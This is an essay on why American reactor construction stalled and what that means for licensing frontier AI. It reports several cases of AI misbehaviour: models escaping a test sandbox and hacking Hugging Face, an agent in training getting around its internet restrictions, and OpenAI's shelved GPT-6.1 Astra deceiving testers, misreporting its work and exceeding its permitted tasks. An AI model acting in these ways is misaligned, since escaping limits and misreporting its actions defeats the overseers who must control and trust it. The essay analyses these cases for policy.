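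Many local veto points may be worse for reactors than a single national one. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds, using data from around the world, that political decentralisation raises the cost of coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants in democracies, and raises it more for nuclear plants. The larger effect would make sense if decentralisation gives local opponents more chances to obstruct, because reactors attract more opposition than most plants. But decentralised countries may differ in other ways that make reactors expensive, and higher costs do not by themselves show that construction halted.

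Central governments can also stop or delay new reactors. In 1981 France's new president, François Mitterrand, dropped a planned reactor site at Plogoff in Brittany after fierce local protests. EDF ordered fewer reactors as the decade went on because demand fell short of forecasts in France too. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, China suspended approvals of new plants until October 2012. This suspension of about 19 months was slightly longer than the NRC's licensing pause after Three Mile Island. But building resumed in China because its state companies still had growing demand and government support, neither of which American utilities had in 1980.

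South Korea's ministry relied heavily on the NRC's rules when it reviewed American-designed reactors, and KEPCO kept building under many of the requirements that critics blame for stopping utilities in the United States. This suggests that the written rules alone were not enough to stop construction, although Korean officials may have applied them less strictly or changed them less often while reactors were being built.

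These comparisons do not show that the other countries built quickly without taking more risk. France and South Korea later made their regulators more independent, and in 2012 and 2013 South Korea discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts. Regulation may still explain part of the American difference. In *Impacts of the Changing Regulatory Landscape on New Nuclear*, Vondracek (2020) draws on interviews with 15 industry experts and concludes that regulation was a major reason the United States fell behind, but that inconsistent local support, varied designs, lost construction experience and the lack of a national directive were also important. Because her interviewees worked in the industry, they had some reason to emphasise regulation, which makes the other causes they named more persuasive.

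### The claim of a 72 percent worldwide fall

The CNAS article links Three Mile Island to a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, citing only "statistical analysis". The most likely source is work by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, though the match is not certain. In *Splitting Atoms*, Fuhrmann (2012) studied reactor construction in 129 countries from 1965 to 2000 and found that major accidents made countries substantially less likely to build reactors, especially democracies and countries without nuclear power.

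If the figure comes from this work, the article probably misdescribes it. Fuhrmann's method estimates the chance that a country starts building any reactors in a given year. A drop in that chance from 10 percent to 2.8 percent is a fall of 72 percent. But the number of reactors could fall by much more or much less, because the method treats a country that starts six reactors the same as one that starts one.

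Csereklyei measured the capacity of new construction instead, in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. In simplified form, her model was:

log(new capacity) = a × log(last year's new capacity) + b × log(last year's energy use) + accident effects + country effects

Csereklyei found no statistically significant worldwide effect of Three Mile Island on construction starts. Her two estimates correspond to falls of about 2 and 14 percent, compared with statistically significant falls of about 56 and 42 percent for Chernobyl. These percentages are rough because countries started no reactors in at least half of the years she observed, but they are a good reason to doubt that Three Mile Island caused anything like a 72 percent fall worldwide. The decline also began before the accident. Csereklyei dates a significant worldwide drop in construction starts to 1977, and the German economic institute DIW dates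 the decline to 1975.

For the United States alone, Csereklyei estimates a large effect that lasted until her data end in 2009. This result is weaker than it looks, because she tried 30,504 combinations of how long three accidents might have affected each country and kept the one that fitted best. She acknowledges that some results are "highly questionable", such as a lasting effect on China from a 1969 accident at a small Swiss reactor. Her data also leave out most American reactors that utilities abandoned during construction, which distorts the trend before the accident. Finally, a model like this will show an effect from Three Mile Island whether the NRC, state governments or a lack of customers caused the American stall, because they all affected the same years.

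The 72 percent figure would be poor evidence against the NRC even if it were correct, because the agency had no authority over foreign utilities. A fall across many countries with different regulators would suggest shared causes, such as slower growth in demand, expensive borrowing and public fear. American rules influenced regulators abroad, but South Korea relied on them and kept building. If Csereklyei is right that the lasting effect was specific to the United States, more of the decline needs an American explanation, and the NRC is one possible cause, along with the states, the courts and a utility industry that depended on private money.

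### What a single licensing body changed

A single licensing body cannot by itself explain the stall, because the United States also had one during the boom. The legal rules for how the regulator used its licensing power changed, as did the ways others could challenge its decisions and utilities' interest in building plants.

Having a single regulator made the system more fragile. The *Calvert Cliffs* ruling disrupted licensing nationwide because one agency issued every licence, and the pause after Three Mile Island held up every finished reactor for the same reason. If each state had licensed its own reactors, a court ruling or an accident in one might not have stopped the others. But New York and Massachusetts would probably have refused Shoreham and Seabrook sooner, and every state would have needed its own reactor experts.

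The premise that nobody could build without the NRC's consent is therefore true, but it explains little about why building stopped. Concentrating licensing in one body probably mattered most during the pauses, when one decision delayed licensing nationwide. Over the following decades, the regulator's mandate, the politics around it and the powers of states, courts and investors mattered more. A second federal licensing body with the same mandate would probably not have led utilities to order reactors again.

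## How the nuclear case is used in the debate on AI licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable AI systems. Opponents of that idea often point to the NRC. But campaigners who want to slow AI down and analysts who worry mainly about an AI disaster also cite the reactor stall. Each group's conclusions about AI depend heavily on why it thinks Americans stopped building reactors.

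### Nuclear power as a warning

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is probably the best-known person to use nuclear power as a warning about AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he blames the stall on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should show a new technology is safe before they use it. He calls the failure to build reactors "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He thinks slowing AI would also lead to deaths, and describes deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder.

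The manifesto does not mention the NRC, but Andreessen brought it up the following March in an interview for his investment firm a16z, *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024). He said that President Nixon had wanted to build 1,000 reactors, and that creating the NRC "guarantees that won't happen".

Andreessen's history is weak. He claims that people invented the precautionary principle to stop nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy, especially on air pollution. Reactor orders had collapsed by the end of the NRC's first year, too soon for its own rules to have been the cause, though the AEC's rules may have contributed.

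The country also had no use for 1,000 reactors. Reactors of 1,000 megawatts each, running as much of the time as American reactors did in 2000, would have produced about 7,700 billion kilowatt-hours that year, about twice what all the country's power plants generated. Andreessen would have used some of the extra electricity for cars, but nobody was selling electric cars in the 1970s, so utilities could not order reactors to power them.

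His proposal for AI is more moderate than the manifesto suggests. He would regulate particular uses and not the underlying technology, so a drug designed with AI would still need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. He also complained that President Biden's 2023 order on AI let about 15 agencies claim authority without settling which was in charge, so he objects to overlapping regulators as well as to a single AI regulator.

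Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a similar argument without relying on reactors. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let people experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses. A reactor that can melt down probably meets that test, so his principle seems to allow some reactor licensing. Supporters and opponents of AI licensing disagree about whether frontier AI also meets it.

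Within days of Andreessen's manifesto, the economist John Quiggin (2023) replied that nuclear power is an outdated technology that has lost to solar. By his figures, the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as the total capacity of its reactors. Comparing capacity overstates solar's contribution, because a gigawatt of reactors produces roughly five times as much electricity as a gigawatt of panels. But 400 gigawatts of panels still produce as much as about 80 gigawatts of reactors, far more than the reactor capacity that starts up in a typical year.

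Cheap solar cannot explain the American stall, since Quiggin himself says solar was still prohibitively expensive in the late 1990s. Cheap solar is a better argument against Andreessen's claim that the country could build the 1,000 reactors now if it wanted to.

Quiggin's defence of precaution is more relevant to AI. He takes the precautionary principle to mean that innovators bear the burden of proof, and he thinks it suits some fields better than others: most people accept it for new medicines, but few would want it for restaurant menus. He doubts the predictions of an AI apocalypse, but he has seen no convincing argument that one can't happen, so he would prefer to slow AI development.

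He gives genetic engineering as an example of precaution working well. Scientists restricted their own experiments in the 1970s, and later research found fairly convincingly that genetically modified food was as safe as other food. American farmers now grow these crops widely. But the European Union has approved hardly any of them for cultivation, so evidence that a technology is safe does not always lead to approval.

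### The fear of a permanent pause

Opponents of a pause in AI development use the stall to argue that a government could end up banning AI without deciding to. A temporary pause might become permanent, as they think happened in Germany, where a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident led to a phase-out. Or regulators might keep raising their standards until no developer could meet them, which is how they explain the American stall. They especially fear a rule that developers must prove their systems safe, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI is not hiding its intentions.

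This argument came up again in 2026, when campaigners called for an immediate pause. They said pausing once would make it easier to pause again if AI became more dangerous. Some opponents replied that an agency created to prevent harm would never have a reason to lift the pause, and cited nuclear power as proof.

The NRC's record does not support such a strong claim. The agency lifted its licensing pause in 1980 and later licensed dozens of reactors. Germany is also a poor example of a regulator refusing to end a pause, because its elected government decided on the phase-out. Other pauses have ended too. Biologists resumed recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, after a voluntary moratorium in 1974. In 2014, the US government paused funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause three years later.

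The worry about proof is harder to answer. Before construction, the AEC required only "reasonable assurance" of safety, not proof. If a law required proof that a frontier AI system was safe, a regulator with no wish to stop AI might still have to refuse every application.

### Evidence that a technology can be slowed

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts much of the critics' account of the NRC but draws a different lesson. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger describes "almost a de facto moratorium" on new American reactors and attributes it to increasingly strict NRC rules. He is unsure why the rules tightened. The agency may have had the wrong incentives, or activists may have deliberately used regulation to slow nuclear power. He concludes that technological development is not inevitable, because political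 decisions can determine whether people use a technology.

Heninger says reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. The Energy Information Administration found that the real overnight cost of reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 rose less than fourfold. If the rise was that much smaller, there is less of it to attribute to regulation.

He also estimates what the country gave up. He supposes that under better rules reactors would supply another 20 percent of American electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. If this cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal, the saving would be:

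800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year

Replacing that much coal would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. If the reactors replaced gas instead, they would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths. The assumed cost advantage depends partly on matching South Korean construction costs, which nobody has independently audited.

Most of these benefits would have gone to people who breathed cleaner air rather than to the utilities that had to pay for the reactors. A utility with falling demand and poor credit had little temptation to build them. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, which also covers two other technologies, AI Impacts says the value at stake was very large, but it could not tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion because it was unclear who could capture that value. If the true figure for reactors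 was near the bottom of that range, the stall is weak evidence that a government could hold back AI companies that expect large profits.

Critics of a long pause also doubt that ordinary regulation could enforce one, because advanced AI becomes cheaper to train every year. Suppose a ban makes computing ten times as expensive, while hardware prices halve every two and a half years. After about eight years, training would cost no more than it did before the ban. If better algorithms also halved the required computing every year, this would take less than two and a half years. Keeping the ban effective might then require governments to monitor researchers and small computers worldwide.

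People who think a long pause is feasible reply that algorithms would improve much more slowly once investors and researchers had moved to other fields. They add that only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could control the supply without watching everyone. The nuclear case partly supports the first argument, since the American industry lost experienced builders and reviewers when work became scarce. But France and China kept building reactors, so the stall is better evidence that one country can slow a technology within its borders than that regulation could stop it worldwide.

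### Accidents and public consent

CNAS thinks accidents, rather than regulators, derailed nuclear power. In a March 2025 commentary, it warned that a single large AI disaster could destroy public trust, stall innovation and leave the United States behind its competitors. It therefore opposed reported plans to dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute. On this view, an effective safety agency protects the industry from the public reaction that would follow a disaster. But CNAS also warned against letting "speculative fears trigger heavy-handed regulations".

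Pethokoukis (2026), in *The axis of US decline*, also emphasises Three Mile Island, which he calls "pretty much the final nail in the coffin" for expanding American nuclear power in the twentieth century. He mainly criticises activists, many of whom he says now oppose nuclear power, AI and the data centres AI needs. He cites a letter from about two hundred environmental groups demanding a halt to new data centres. His remedy is to keep building, which is little help in deciding how to design a licensing body.

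The order figures are a problem for both accounts, because about nine tenths of the fall in reactor orders came before the Three Mile Island accident. Chernobyl would be better evidence for CNAS, since Csereklyei found large and statistically significant falls in reactor construction worldwide after it. But no American regulator could have prevented an accident at a Soviet reactor. If a foreign AI disaster would do the same damage to the American industry, a careful American authority could only partly protect it.

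The reaction to an accident can also do more harm than the accident. AI Impacts cites the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution and cost about $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage. They value the reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk at about $200 million a year. CNAS could fairly reply that this is another reason to prevent the first accident.

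In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CNAS published a commentary calling this a warning shot. The incident led to more calls for regulation, but it was much less visible to the public than Three Mile Island, so it may tell us little about how people would react to an AI disaster that killed someone.

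### Borrowing nuclear safety methods

An AI regulator could also learn from how engineers assess reactors. Guerra and Khlaaf defend these methods mainly to protect nuclear safety from the AI industry's demand for power. They credit the engineer Chauncey Starr with formalising, in 1969, the first frameworks for analysing the risks of civilian nuclear power. Starr distinguished between how likely an accident is, which scientists can study, and how much risk is acceptable, which depends on public values.

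The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 applied this approach by estimating the probability of whole sequences of failures. For example, suppose a hypothetical reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years. Its emergency system fails one time in 100, and so does the backup. If the two fail independently, the reactor loses all cooling with a yearly probability of:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or once in 100,000 years

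But if a fire could also disable both systems at once, as nearly happened at Browns Ferry, and did so in one of every 1,000 losses of cooling, the yearly probability would rise to about 0.00011, or once in 9,000 years. Engineers can see from this that separating the cables would help more than making either system slightly more reliable.

The method works only if people have thought of the important ways a system can fail. The 1975 study overlooked earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979. AI developers would find the method even harder to apply, because they have no long record of failure rates.

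Guerra and Khlaaf also object to using language models to write reactor licence applications. They argue that applicants need to understand for themselves why their plant is safe, and that a small mistake could be catastrophic. The same objection would apply to an AI developer that let its own models write its safety case. Critics of ratcheting could also argue that risk assessment is of limited use if the regulator overrides the result, as the NRC did when it required the containment spray system in 1997.

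People also compare AI with nuclear weapons, but that is a separate argument. Non-proliferation agreements try to stop more countries from acquiring weapons, partly by keeping track of uranium and plutonium. Someone who thinks these agreements are a poor model for AI, because software is much easier to copy than uranium, could still support or oppose licensing AI systems. The reactor stall is not evidence about treaties on nuclear weapons or on AI.

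### Who can block an AI system today

At the end of 2026, none of the main American or European measures on frontier AI gives a public body the veto that a single AI authority would have.

| Measure | Status | What the authority can do | Is it a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Law | Request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 | Proposed | Keep a developer off the market if it does not take part in a federal evaluation | Not quite |
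| State transparency and audit laws | Vary by state | Penalise developers that break reporting or audit rules | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Nothing it can enforce | No |
| China's rules for public generative AI services | In force since 2023 | Keep a service off the market until it is registered | In effect, yes |

The European Commission has the strongest power of the Western authorities. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If it finds a serious risk, it can request that the provider restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the company doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. If officials do nothing, the model stays on sale, whereas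 a reactor can't operate without an NRC licence.

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer to a licence. It would require developers of the largest AI systems to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that deployed a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill does not require developers to pass the evaluation. It would also require the department to propose a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. In 2023 the same senators published a framework that called for an independent body to license advanced AI.

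The Department of Energy would be an odd choice to run a strict licensing system, because it inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power.

State laws leave the decision to deploy with the developer. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An audit requirement adds outside scrutiny, but an auditor's criticism does not block a release unless the law gives it that effect. The White House accord is voluntary, so a developer can ignore it without breaking the law.

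China has the closest thing to an AI licence. Before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. This is formally a filing, but officials test the models, and companies generally wait for registration before they launch. Several hundred services have registered. The tests focus largely on political content, so they are a poor guide to how a regulator would judge catastrophic risk.

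Even a true deployment licence would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because the models were still in testing. To prevent a similar incident, a law would have to require developers to get permission before training or testing a dangerous system, much as a utility needs a construction permit before building a reactor.

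## What each explanation predicts for a single AI authority

No Western government has given one public body a veto over frontier AI, so nobody can directly observe how such an authority would behave. The explanations of the reactor stall predict different outcomes. If regulatory ratcheting stopped the reactors, an AI authority could do great damage even if it rejected almost no applications. If utilities stopped building because they ran short of customers and money, the same authority should mostly cause delay, as long as AI developers have plenty of both.

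### How to tell the explanations apart

If ratcheting caused the stall, we should expect a single AI authority to refuse few applications. After an incident, the authority would write new rules and apply them to systems still in training or under review, because their developers still need its approval. Each round of rules would make approval more expensive. Small developers would probably withdraw first, since testing and paperwork cost about as much for a company with few customers as for one with many. The clearest sign would be a fall in applications while sales of approved systems kept growing.

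Ratcheting would be harder to recognise in AI than in nuclear power. A large reactor designed in 1975 was about as dangerous as one designed in 1970, so a steep rise in requirements needed an explanation. Each frontier AI system is more capable than the last, so closer scrutiny may be justified. A fair test would compare the cost of approving systems of similar capability in different years. Suppose one developer spends $10 million on approval, and three years later another spends $40 million on approval for a similar system. If nobody has discovered a new danger in the meantime, that looks like ratcheting.

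Someone would have to record these costs from the start. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), and the auditors' records could provide a baseline.

If demand and finance were the cause, developers would treat the authority's review as an expensive delay. They would stay in the queue through a suspension, deploy soon after approval and apply again with their next system. Deployment would stall only when customers or investors lost interest, and it would then stall even if the authority approved every application, as happened with the ten licensed reactors whose owners never started building. Applications would rise and fall with sales and investment, and barely respond to changes in the rules.

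It could also take both causes together to stop a project. Suppose a developer expects to make $10 billion from a new system, and rules written after an incident add $4 billion to the cost of approval. The developer still expects to make $6 billion, so it goes ahead. If a slump instead cuts the expected profit to $3 billion and there are no new rules, it also goes ahead. With both the slump and the rules, it would expect to lose $1 billion, so it gives up.

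In that case, applications should recover after an incident during a boom but not after a similar one during a slump. Reactor orders had already collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, which fits this pattern, though a single case cannot confirm it. Incidents and slumps may also coincide more often than the example suggests, because a serious incident can scare off customers.

### Money

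A utility earns nothing from a half-built reactor, but an AI developer waiting for approval can keep selling its older systems. The developer can also offer a new system to all its customers after training it once, whereas a utility has to build another reactor to supply more power. Both differences make a delay easier for an AI developer to survive, which makes a halt less likely.

AI developers have large fixed computing costs. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in favour of licensing, relays a report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade. About 80 percent of this is reportedly non-cancellable. Spread evenly, the commitment would come to about $52 billion a year, about $41 billion of it non-cancellable.

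A month's wait for approval would waste less than a twelfth of that, because the same computers can run older models or train new ones. But a ban long enough to make sales fall could put a developer in the position of the Washington Public Power Supply System, with enormous obligations and too little to sell. In this respect, financial commitments make AI companies more vulnerable to a long halt. They also give the companies a strong reason to fight one, and Common Dreams predicts that the commitments will discourage even pauses that a company's own safety researchers recommend.

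For now, AI companies can raise money much more easily than utilities could. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, having reportedly hoped to raise more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion. In 1980, a typical utility's shares sold for less than book value.

Use of AI is growing quickly too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62 percent more than in September. These researchers do not pay the list price, so the figure is evidence of demand rather than revenue.

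If weak demand and finance stopped the reactors, current demand and finance for AI suggest that a single authority would delay development rather than halt it. But those conditions could change before the authority had written its rules, just as reactor orders collapsed within two years of their 1973 peak.

### Months of training

American reactors begun in the early 1970s took about eleven years to build, but AI developers produce new systems much faster. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A developer facing a new rule can often meet it in the next system instead of tearing out years of finished work. This removes much of what made ratcheting so expensive for utilities.

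The fast pace also means that a system can become outdated while the authority is still reviewing it.

### What a one-year review costs

Suppose a regulator spends a year reviewing a finished reactor that could run for 60 years. If the plant's closing date does not move, the owner loses one sixtieth of its operating life, or 1.7 percent. The financial loss is larger, because early income is worth more than late income to an owner with debts. At a real discount rate of 5 percent, losing the first year costs the owner about 5 percent of the value of the plant's lifetime output. But once the reactor starts, its electricity is as useful as it would have been a year earlier.

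An AI system loses value in a different way, because newer systems overtake it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a system can handle. A 50 percent time horizon of ten hours means that the system should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert ten hours. If the horizon of the newest systems doubles at a steady rate, then by the end of a review it will exceed the reviewed system's horizon by a factor of:

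Gap = 2^(length of review ÷ doubling time)

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original measure. At that rate, a system approved after a twelve-month review would be three doublings, or a factor of eight, behind the newest one. If the approved system had a time horizon of ten hours when its developer applied, the newest system would have a horizon of 80 hours by the time of approval. The table shows how much this gap depends on the two assumptions.

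| Length of review | Gap if horizons double every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 24 months | 64 | 11 | 4 |

The four-month figure holds up fairly well as a description of METR's own tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so the gap after a year would be between about 6.6 and 10. The horizons themselves were much less certain, but the example does not depend on them.

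Work outside the tests may not improve at the same pace. OpenAI estimates that in March its agents completed 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that by October they completed 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. So the length of task they could complete at a success rate of about a quarter more than doubled in seven months, although researchers may also have changed which tasks they assigned. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses an 80 percent success rate instead, and finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. A business that needs reliable work would probably lose less from a one-year review than the factor of eight implies.

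A horizon eight times as long also does not make a system eight times as useful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most tasks in METR's tests also have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

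Finally, the example assumes that development continues at full speed during the review. Under that assumption, a fixed review period delays progress but does not slow it. If every system waits a year, the public always has last year's best system, and the approved systems still double their horizon every four months. The lasting damage comes from reviews that keep getting longer. If each year's decisions take k months longer than the previous year's, then:

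Pace of approved systems = (1 − k ÷ 12) × pace of newest systems

If review times grow by six months a year, the pace halves, and the horizon of approved systems doubles every eight months instead of every four. Reviews of reactor construction permits lengthened about that fast between 1966 and 1970, according to Longstreth and colleagues' figures. If review times grew by twelve months a year, the authority would never approve anything better than what the public already had, even if it refused nothing. Ratcheting pushes review times towards that rate of growth, though no authority could sustain it for long without an outcry.

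Slow reviews would hurt AI more than nuclear power because AI progresses rapidly. The NRC took eight years or more to issue most of its combined licences, and an AI authority that slow would approve systems after they had become obsolete.

### Changes after release

A utility might have had to reroute cables through finished rooms to meet the NRC's fire rules. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every user at once. New rules for AI systems already in use would therefore cost much less than a backfit, which weakens the ratcheting forecast. An authority might also approve systems more readily if it could reverse a mistake. But the high cost of rebuilding plants was one of the main arguments for restraining the NRC, and an AI authority may add requirements more freely if each one seems cheap.

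Some faults take time to fix. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how OpenAI had to balance making a model more persistent on difficult tasks against keeping it within the limits users set. A developer may need to train the model further to find this balance, and that training may make it worse at something else.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that many advanced models are at least partly open source, so others can copy and modify them. Nobody can recall these models once people have downloaded them. Approval before release is therefore the last chance to prevent harm, and an authority would have good reason to be stricter about them.

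### Use inside the company and release abroad

Unlike a finished reactor, which is useless to its owner without an operating licence, a finished AI system can be very useful to its developer before anyone else has access to it. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express, it found that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remained in control. Unreleased models played a large part. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had mostly not sped up.

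A veto over deployment alone would therefore be unlikely to halt AI development. It could still keep the benefits from the public while the developer used better systems privately, and private use has its own dangers. According to Mint, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September 2026 and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training about two and a half hours later. As with the Hugging Face incident, a deployment authority would have had no power to intervene.

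Foreign competition also makes a complete halt less likely. A French reactor could not supply electricity to Ohio, but Americans can use a foreign AI system over the internet. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input as easy to control as uranium or plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China. An American authority might therefore slow American companies without stopping the technology.

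This makes one part of the ratcheting forecast more likely, because dissatisfied applicants could release their systems elsewhere first. The largest developers could not easily leave altogether, since much of their staff and computing is in the United States and they would lose American customers. But the government would worry about falling behind, so the authority would face more pressure to decide quickly than the NRC did in the 1980s.

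### The value of what people go without

When utilities cancelled reactors, their customers still got electricity from coal and gas plants, and few noticed a change. If an authority delayed a new AI system, people would likewise still have the last system it had approved. They would lose only the difference between the two systems, but that difference could become large if doubling times were short.

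OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. These researchers are unusually heavy users, and they were comparing the newest agents with none, so their answers overstate the loss from using last year's agents instead.

If an AI authority delays a better system, users who know the system exists will complain, and so will the developers who want to sell it. The NRC faced no such pressure over reactors that nobody had proposed. Complaints make a halt less likely, but nobody would lobby for benefits they don't know about, such as a drug that the delayed system might have helped to discover.

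### The harm from a wrong approval

The accident at Three Mile Island exposed people nearby to very little radiation. Chernobyl was far worse, but did most of its damage in one region. Some AI developers warn of much greater harm. According to a Common Dreams article, Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The article argues that insurance and lawsuits cannot deal with such a risk because they only pay for damage after it happens. It concludes that the law must require approval first.

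Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. Suppose a year's delay costs the public $50 billion in lost benefits and reduces the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand. The delay is worthwhile if the catastrophe would do more than $50 trillion of damage. If the delay reduces the chance by one in a hundred, the threshold falls to $5 trillion. For a disaster that would do $1 billion of damage, even eliminating the risk would not justify the delay.

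People who think a catastrophe is plausible will therefore support requirements that would have been absurd for a reactor, while those who don't will see them as ratcheting. There is no record of failures to settle the question. This pushes an authority towards caution more strongly than anything in the nuclear case. It also means that a halt to AI would not by itself prove that the authority had made a mistake.

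### Two stops in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, although no law required it to seek approval. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, and tried to use external tools when this was unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company announced the decision the day before its annual conference for software developers, when having a new model to sell would presumably have helped it.

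By 19 November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, it matched Anthropic's newest model on one index of capabilities and was slightly behind on another. So OpenAI replaced the shelved model within eight weeks and was still close to the leading model. This fits the forecast that strong demand turns a stop into a delay.

OpenAI's decision to scrap a model release is limited evidence about a public authority. OpenAI could reverse the decision without persuading anyone else, and it kept selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. It also stood to gain from the next release, whereas an authority would mostly risk blame. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users, but no outside body checks where the company sets that bar.

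The episode also shows how an authority's records could mislead. If OpenAI had needed a licence, it would have withdrawn its application or never filed one. Someone counting withdrawals years later could have blamed the authority for a decision the company based on its own tests. The NRC's list of cancelled reactors has the same problem.

In an earlier stop, American export controls ended access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. A stop of less than three weeks again looks like a delay rather than a halt. But export controls work differently from a licensing system, and the short duration does not show that customer demand ended the controls.

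### Design lessons that depend on ratcheting

Several proposals for an AI authority make sense mainly as protection against steadily tightening regulation. If weak demand and financing problems stopped the reactors, these measures would lead to few extra AI deployments while still weakening safety checks.

The most obvious safeguard is a deadline, which would stop reviews from getting longer every year. An executive order of June 2026 created a review of up to 30 days for frontier models. The review is voluntary and gives the government no power to block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026), but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the framework that followed as "de facto" licensing. With a four-month doubling time, a 30-day review would leave an approved system behind the frontier by a factor of only about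 1.2.

The safety objection is that 30 days may be too short to find anything out. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks and covered one question at one company. Even then, METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A developer could also use up the time by answering slowly, unless the authority could pause the deadline, as the NRC now can when an applicant causes the delay. The law would have to specify what happens when time runs out. Automatic approval would put the public at risk whenever the authority had too few staff, and automatic refusal would bring back the problem the deadline was meant to solve.

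A cost-benefit test for new rules, like the one in the NRC's backfit rule, would require the authority to show that a requirement was worth its cost. This would help most with minor requirements that accumulate over the years. However, developers can add up their costs fairly precisely, while the authority has to guess how likely a catastrophe is. In the $50 billion example, the result depends almost entirely on that guess. Congress could exempt rules against catastrophic harm from the test, much as the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. But then the authority could avoid the test by describing any rule as protection against catastrophe.

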